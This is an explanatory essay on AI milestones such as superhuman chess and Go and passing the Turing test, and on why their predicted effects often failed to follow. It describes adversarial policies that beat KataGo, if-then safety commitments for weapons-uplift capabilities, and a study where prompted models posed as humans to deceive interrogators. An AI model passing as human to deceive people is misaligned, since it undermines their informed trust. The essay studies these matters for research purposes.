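# When AI reaches a milestone and the predicted consequences do not follow

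## Milestones, predicted consequences and if-then commitments

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) opens with the Turing test. In the popular version, a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. People had treated that as a distant goal for decades. OpenAI recalled the test "whooshing by" while daily life carried on. The company wrote that some great new products came of it and "not much about the world changed".

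OpenAI offered no measurements to support this remark, which helped its later argument that models at roughly the level of late 2025 should face little extra regulation. Still, the pattern is familiar. AI systems have beaten the world chess champion, passed the bar exam and matched expert virologists on written tests. People had expected such achievements to have large effects on jobs, security or public life, but often the effects did not come, came years late, or took a form nobody had described. Several effects that commentators had long called absent began to appear in 2026.

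### What counts as a milestone

A milestone is a publicly recognisable achievement by an AI system, such as beating a champion or passing an exam. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, took 18 milestones from an earlier survey and added four. The new ones were meant to be easy to understand, to have clear criteria for deciding whether they had happened, and to reveal something important about AI progress. None of these requirements concerns effects on the world, so a milestone can be a good marker of progress in AI but a poor guide to those effects.

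Many milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a task, a metric and the phenomenon they stand for. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Researchers can directly observe the task and the metric, but not the phenomenon.

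A predicted consequence is an effect on the world that someone said, before the milestone, would follow from it. The prediction has to come first because it is easy to decide afterwards what a milestone ought to have caused. Vague predictions are hard to check. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises people who expect AI to bring a sudden change to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why.

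In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that the first atomic bomb had unmistakably worked, and that its use had immediate effects on the war and then on world politics. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most tasks) will have neither an unmistakable moment of success nor immediate effects. The point about effects applies at least as well to a chess match or an exam pass. Anyone can see that a model has passed the bar exam, but much has to happen before that affects lawyers.

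### The chain from a score to an effect

Someone who predicts a consequence from a milestone is assuming, usually without saying so, that five things will hold:

- V (valid): the score reflects the ability people take it to reflect.
- W (works): the ability holds up in real work.
- A (adopted): people and organisations take the system up.
- K (keeps pace): the rest of the process speeds up enough for the ability to matter.
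- N (not cancelled): other people do not adjust in ways that undo the effect.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

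A model can have an ability and still disappoint in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. One recurring mistake was treating performance with AI help, or over a short period, as a lasting gain in ability. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces similar disappointments to difficulty fitting tools into existing work, time spent checking their output, and benefits that vary a lot between users. Users, vendors and developers all expected too much. These papers are useful accounts of how deployments go wrong but weaker evidence of how often, since the 28 cases come from a study of the mismatch between benchmark scores and usefulness, and models have improved quickly since most of these deployments.

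People then have to use the technology. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI because firms must build products, train staff and reorganise, and because laws and norms have to catch up. Others expect it to go much faster. There is a lag at present. OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", and *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

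Even a widely used AI system may speed up only one of several steps in a process. The whole process is then limited by a bottleneck, a step that AI has not sped up. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that produces many new technical ideas, all of which may still have to wait for physical testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will not let AI systems run large medical experiments on people by themselves, so no system can fully do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

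Finally, people may respond in ways that prevent the predicted harm. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) imagines a model that is very good at committing large-scale fraud. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on fraud detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and this might remove most of the opportunity for fraud before the losses grew very large.

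If the consequence C follows a milestone M exactly when all five conditions hold, its probability is a product:

$$P(C \mid M) = P(V \mid M)\, P(W \mid M,V)\, P(A \mid M,V,W)\, P(K \mid M,V,W,A)\, P(N \mid M,V,W,A,K)$$

Suppose each of the five factors is 0.8. Their product is about 0.33, so the consequence will probably not follow, even though the forecaster is fairly confident of every step. For the product to exceed 0.5, five equal factors must each be above about 0.87. A single low factor can also make the consequence unlikely, since four factors of 0.95 and one of 0.2 give 0.16. A forecaster can therefore be right about the milestone and reasonable about every later step, but still be wrong about the consequence.

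Risk analysts do similar arithmetic for harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) gives a simplified version with three factors: the probability that a capability exists, that someone misuses it given that it exists, and that harm occurs given the misuse. Estimating even one of these factors is hard. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), researchers asked security experts about one step of a cyberattack on a large company, creating working malware. They told the experts that criminals succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, then showed them benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and asked what the success rate would be if a model could solve each one. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.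 Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers discarded responses from two people who had misread what was asked, and opinions diverged widely.

### Why the factors must be conditional

Each factor in the product assumes that the earlier conditions already hold, so multiplying separate, unconditional guesses gives wrong answers. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 75%, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and the later estimates should have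 reflected that.

Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way when they use the overall chance of a consequence instead of its chance given the milestone. Say there is a 60% chance that a system performs well in real work. Firms have an 80% chance of adopting it if it does and a 5% chance if it does not, so the overall chance of adoption is 50%. The chance that the system performs well and firms adopt it is 60% × 80%, or 48%, but someone who uses the overall figure multiplies 60% by 50% and gets 30%. The same error can also make an estimate too high. Banks have no reason to respond to a fraud tool that nobody uses, so the overall chance that they do not respond looks high. That chance is much lower if criminals have adopted the tool widely, so using the overall figure overestimates the chance that criminals adopt it and banks do not respond.

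*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the need for conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky would rather people stopped estimating probabilities by multiplying across stages altogether. He worries that forecasters avoid numbers like 0.95, so they can push almost any estimate towards zero by listing more stages. That is a good reason to keep the list short and allow high probabilities, but it doesn't make the multiplication wrong. A separate mistake is to treat a step as necessary when it isn't. If the effect can arrive by another route, the product covers only one route and the total probability is higher.

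### Six verdicts

Six verdicts cover what can become of a predicted consequence. One milestone can earn several, because people usually predicted more than one thing.

- *Followed*: the effect came at about the predicted size and time.
- *Came late*: the effect came, but well after the predicted date, or well after the date that forecasters plainly had in mind if they gave none.
- *Came smaller*: the effect went in the predicted direction but fell far short of the predicted size, in the extreme case so far short that nobody can find it.
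- *Came in another form*: the milestone did change something, but a different thing, or for different people.
- *Was prevented*: someone acted on the warning, and the action stopped the effect.
- *Cannot yet be judged*: the predicted date is still ahead, or nobody has measured the effect, or the only measurements are lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened.

The verdict "was prevented" needs the most care. An averted disaster later looks much like a false alarm, which is unfair to whoever gave the warning. But a forecaster can also excuse any failed prediction by claiming that the warning worked. The verdict should require a specific action and some reason to think the predicted effect would have happened without it.

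### If-then commitments

Some people make promises about milestones as well as predictions. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as limits on access, filters against misuse and protection of the model's files. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explained the idea through one extended example. (He is a supporter as well as an explainer, having helped to develop the idea in 2023.)

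The example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a relative novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. If a model could give the same help, anyone with access to it would have an adviser.

Karnofsky's commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He calls such a capability a tripwire, though the more common name for the level of ability that triggers a commitment is a capability threshold. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user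 from getting this advice, and must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it. Part of the appeal is that people can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is two years away or fifty.

The ideal test of whether a model has crossed the threshold would be to give novices the model, give a control group only search engines and textbooks, and see who could build the weapon. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much better people do with an AI system than with their other tools. Nobody can safely run that experiment. Evaluators can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which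 was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. The questions are much easier than the real task, so failing them is reassuring, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky later proposed preparing the hardest tests that could be run safely, and conceded that a model could pass even these without raising real-world risk.

The commitment is therefore triggered by a capability, although the harm depends on the whole chain. Karnofsky acknowledges that tight enough control over DNA synthesis, for example, might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats capabilities as a "proxy" for the risk of severe harm, and maps them to test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI companies set thresholds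 for what models can do but none for the risk itself. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and size of harm. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. At least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many did not explicitly connect capabilities to real-world impact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds.

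Weapons thresholds can still be useful when diffusion is slow. An economic forecast comes true only if millions of people change how they work, whereas the weapons scenario requires one malicious person with access, so the adoption step is far easier to satisfy. The stakes also differ. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, and wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost. If a chain has five links with a probability of 0.5 each, it holds about 3% of the time, and the expected damage from a $100 billion catastrophe is about $3 billion. A developer could therefore think the harm unlikely and still have good reason to prepare. At 0.2 each, the expected damage falls to $32 million, which would probably not justify delaying a major model. The developer cannot tell from a test score alone which of these situations it is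 in.

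## Superhuman chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, described a chess program they had written. They wrote that chess was worth working on because anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

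In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*). Deep Blue could only play chess, and soon afterwards the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved". Experts had also been wrong about the timing, in both directions. Simon expected a computer champion thirty years too early, while McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that only a year before the match he had told his AI students that computers would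 need many more years to challenge the best humans.

Newell died in 1992, before Deep Blue played Kasparov, but he had already taken a more modest view of games than in his 1958 remark. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, listed game-playing beside theorem-proving and medical diagnosis as one strand of the field's work. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in February 1996, when Deep Blue won the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. "I used to think chess required thought," he told reporters, in remarks printed in The Spokesman-Review, and he now realised that it didn't. Years later, in a profile that Longreads excerpted as *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", since he said its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

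After Deep Blue's win, Hofstadter had to accept either that the machine was a general intelligence or that chess did not require one. Only the second was believable once people knew how Deep Blue worked. His change of view can look like moving the goalposts, and people have revised their idea of intelligence after other milestones too.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue relied on search. In outline:

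1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, which produced a branching tree of possible continuations.
2. At the ends of the branches it scored each position with a formula that IBM's engineers and chess advisers had tuned by hand. The formula weighed the pieces on the board, the safety of the kings, the arrangement of the pawns and many other features.
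3. It worked back towards the current position, assuming that it would always pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would pick the lowest.

For a position $s$, where $s'$ stands for any position one move later, the value is

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{score}(s) & \text{at the end of a branch} \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if it is the machine's turn} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if it is the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

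Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the machine, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply that is worse for the machine each time, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. If it has examined B first, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5, without examining any other replies to A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation. Several people invented it, including Newell and Simon.

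Deep Blue otherwise relied on speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a typical three-minute turn, according to the Washington Examiner. To an opponent, this could look like insight. In the 1996 game that Deep Blue won, it offered a pawn for no immediate return. Kasparov, in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". A human plays such a move on instinct, but a machine can find it by calculating far enough ahead to reach the compensation.

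### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Deep Blue's method fails in Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a Go position has about 250. Without pruning, looking six moves ahead in chess means checking about 1.8 billion lines, which would take Deep Blue nine seconds. In Go it means checking about 240 trillion, which would take two weeks at the same speed. Nobody could write a good scoring formula for Go either, because whether most groups will survive stays unclear until late in the game.

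AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned its evaluations instead. A policy network, trained at first on expert human games, gave each possible move a probability. A value network, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a position. The search used both to decide where to look, and repeatedly followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

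$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has found for the move so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for a move with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move again, so $Q$ gradually matters more than $P$. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

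AlphaZero, which followed later in 2017, used no human games and began by playing randomly against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the moves chosen by the search, and its value estimates towards the actual results. Because search finds better moves than the network alone, learning from those moves improves the network, and the next search starts from the improved version. The same method produced superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

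AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue, but each trained network still played only one game. Both methods also depended on exact rules that a computer can simulate, complete information about the position, and an undisputed result. Most situations outside games do not provide these.

### The inference from people to machines

Hofstadter's prediction rested on how people play chess. Excellent players use memory, planning and judgement, which they also use for other tasks, so it seemed that a machine would need the same general abilities. But every human player has general intelligence, so watching humans could not show that chess requires it. A strong chess rating might be decent evidence of planning ability in a person but no evidence of it in a machine that reaches the rating by a different method.

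The prediction failed at validity, the first link in the chain from a score to an effect. Its verdict is an extreme case of *came smaller*, since nobody has found any general intelligence in Deep Blue. The 1958 remark is harder to judge because "core" is vague. Search has proved useful for a lot of intellectual work, but a successful chess machine didn't reveal how people think.

### What happened to human players

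Chess remained popular after programs surpassed the best human players. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Registered accounts far outnumber regular players, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television drama, so chess programs explain only a limited part of it. The prize fund for the world championship match was smaller in 2024, at $2.5 million, than in 1990, when Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

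AI's toll on a top player was more visible in Go than in chess. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol first thought he had to study more. He retired in November 2019, giving as one reason that even the best human could no longer be the best player.

The Go professionals who kept playing got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after either choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the 3-point difference. Move quality was comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

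The first move in each game that departed from every recorded game also came earlier after AlphaGo. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points below other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which closed most of the gap. The gains per move are small, but a player makes about 30 of a game's first 60 moves, where learning from AI seems to be concentrated.

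Players were doing more than repeating memorized AI moves. The improvement remained when Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and it also appeared after move 20, when 99% of games no longer followed any known sequence. But the study has no control group, and it graded moves with KataGo, which many players also train with, so some of the measured gain may come from players imitating KataGo's style rather than playing better.

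The timing of the improvement suggests that it came from access to AI tools rather than from AlphaGo's victory itself. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found little improvement in the 19 months after Lee's defeat. The marked gains came after October 2017, when open-source programs let players see estimated win rates and explore how the AI would answer a different move.

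Some changes were smaller than expected. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), many people thought after 2016 that standard openings would disappear. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. Variety had been falling since the 1980s, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. This finding and the rise in novelty can both be true, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, while the study that found more novelty followed much longer sequences.

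Even real changes in style may have begun earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals' tolerance for this complexity began rising around 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. The researchers link the start of the rise to early search programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs seem unlikely to be the full explanation, since they still needed large handicaps against professionals, and the spread of online play is at least as plausible a cause.

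In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul and won 250 million won and a car. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. According to Yangcheng Evening News' report on the second game (2026), he also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. His win was still remarkable, because another top program beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual fast games with the same head start, according to the Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*. In the second game Shin Jinseo steered into a notoriously complicated corner sequence whose answers he had memorised from KataGo.

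### Beating a superhuman program with a bad strategy

A player who knows the right trick can beat a superhuman Go program without a handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

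KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) showed that this helped little. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but it lost 92% of games after that attacker received some further training. Neither nine alternating rounds of attack and defence nor a different type of neural network solved the problem.

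AlphaGo's victory was still not a fluke. Superhuman programs soundly beat people who play sensible Go, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness in the years since its release. But a match against a champion tests a program against good moves. It reveals little about worst-case performance, and it gave no hint that a program this strong could miss a danger that beginners easily learn to see. People who took superhuman results as proof of a superhuman understanding of Go repeated Hofstadter's mistake.

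### Effects that few people forecast

AlphaGo had a large political effect in China, where Go began. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) reported that a former world number one gave Ke Jie a 10% chance of winning even one game against AlphaGo in Wuzhen in May 2017. That July, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. A national plan takes longer than two months to prepare, so the Wuzhen match can't have prompted it. AlphaGo's victories more likely added urgency and public support to a plan officials already wanted.

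The methods also worked on some problems outside games. Marc Lanctot, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), remembers researchers trying AlphaGo on all sorts of problems. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's approach to find faster ways of multiplying some matrices. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained in a similar way on formal proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases a computer can check the answer exactly, as it can in a game.

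The Go milestone was important, and *came in another form* is a fair verdict on it. But the later reuse of AlphaGo's methods hardly depended on the match, since they would have been just as useful if Lee had won 3–2. Deep Blue also beat a champion in a widely watched match, and its special-purpose chips and hand-tuned formula were used far less elsewhere. The reaction in China did depend on AlphaGo winning, but it would have been much the same if AlphaGo had won by Deep Blue's methods.

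## Conversation that passes as human

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the original Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to pick the person. Turing called this the imitation game and offered it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted how well machines would play and how people would come to talk about them.

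### Turing's two predictions

Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer would therefore have to fool the interrogator in at least 30% of games. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so interrogators could still do better than chance under his prediction. He thought the computer would need to store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 digits in 1950.

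He also predicted that opinion would change enough by the end of the century for people to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing did not claim that success in the game would cause this change, but his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson suggests how it might. Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet prompted by emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that people rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined a machine defending the word choices in its sonnet under questioning. He expected that if a machine answered that well, most people who agreed with Jefferson would accept the test rather than doubt that anyone else had a mind.

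### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Later writers attached much more significance to the test. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, payable to charity, that no computer would pass by 2029. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that a pass would be momentous but disagreed about whether it would happen. Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. He predicted that once a machine reached that level it would "necessarily soar past it", and that people would treat such machines as if they were conscious.

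Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, because he thought the exam relied on remembered facts. But he doubted that a computer could talk convincingly about having a body and feelings. He argued that people learn most of this from experience and never write it down, so a machine could not pick it up from books.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out far stricter rules than Turing's five minutes of questioning. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

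In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human. That is just above Turing's 30%, but two fewer votes would have put it below. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil posted a transcript, found the program lacking and did not accept that it had passed. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

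The bet had no winner as of April 2026, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, forecasters there put the chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules at 85%.

### The three-party study

The best evidence on Turing's first prediction comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a journal article first released as a preprint in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The software delayed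 the AI's messages so that its typing speed would not give it away.

Earlier studies had often shown interrogators one witness at a time, so an interrogator who called everybody human would have passed every machine. With two witnesses, an interrogator who judges the machine to be human must also judge the real person to be a machine. Jones and Bergen also preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient definition of passing afterwards. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the strongest systems.

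The researchers tested two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the AI as the human. It includes ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers used to check that interrogators were paying attention.

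| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people, and LLaMa-3.1 was overall about as convincing as the real people. Both models scored far above Turing's 30%. With the basic prompt, both still exceeded 30% overall, though not among the undergraduates. GPT-4o's poor result is weak evidence of the model's ability, because Jones and Bergen never gave it the persona prompt in this study. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

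ELIZA came within three percentage points of Turing's 30% mark among interrogators recruited on Prolific, which suggests the mark is low. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude and they expected an AI to be polite. People in the 1960s would probably not have reasoned this way, because no one had yet used a polite chatbot.

### Why the persona prompt matters

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more intelligent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out what that takes.

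One could object that the model passed because of stylistic tricks. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that tricks can't fully explain the result, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Their first point is convincing, and Turing would probably have agreed with it, since he expected a machine playing the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The last point is weaker, because if an interrogator looks mainly at style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes stiffly.

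Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the way a witness wrote. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which is how a machine can score above 50%. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instruction to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

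The results counted against Kapor's argument about experience. Interrogators' questions about human experiences were among their least effective, probably because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. But few did either, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

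### Short chats and untrained judges

The median five-minute game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen tested whether more time would help interrogators. They ran another preregistered study on Prolific with 15-minute games, in which a typical conversation ran to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose over the real person 59% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa-3.1 had scored 65% in five-minute games with the same kind of participants, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. The results are good evidence against the idea that interrogators only needed a few more minutes, but much weaker evidence about how they would do with two hours.

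The other common objection is that the judges were amateurs. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting them. The undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life, did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, but GPT-4.5 still fooled them most of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let people practise with feedback, and any of these might make a difference.

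Neither objection affects Turing's prediction, which specified five minutes and an average interrogator. That prediction *came late*, by about 25 years. Both objections are serious for the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because its committee can pick expert judges and give them two hours with each candidate.

### General intelligence

Kurzweil expected machines to match people in conversation first and then pull ahead of them. Instead, language models already knew far more than any interrogator and had to hide it to pass as human. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know.

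The 15-minute results are also evidence against the idea that the test measures general intelligence. GPT-5 was much more capable than LLaMa-3.1, which Meta had released a year earlier, but their scores were only about four points apart. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and a test of this kind would have shown little of that improvement, because a model that already passes for human can score almost no higher.

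Researchers had mostly stopped using the test by the time a model passed it. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes the test as a formal benchmark that was largely abandoned years ago, although the idea behind it still shapes discussion of general intelligence. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" to find out whether general intelligence had arrived. As with chess, the inference failed on validity, because people had assumed that a machine could hold a humanlike conversation only if it had the rest of human intelligence. Kurzweil can fairly reply that he meant a much harder test, so his version *cannot yet be judged*.

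### Use, attachment and fraud

OpenAI's remark that little changed when AI passed the Turing test is true of the result itself, but it poorly describes the effect of fluent chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Hundreds of millions of them had started using it before a model first passed a rigorous three-party test, and they knew they were talking to a machine. Fluency made chatbots easy to use, but the ability to pass as human, which the test measures, had very little to do with their spread.

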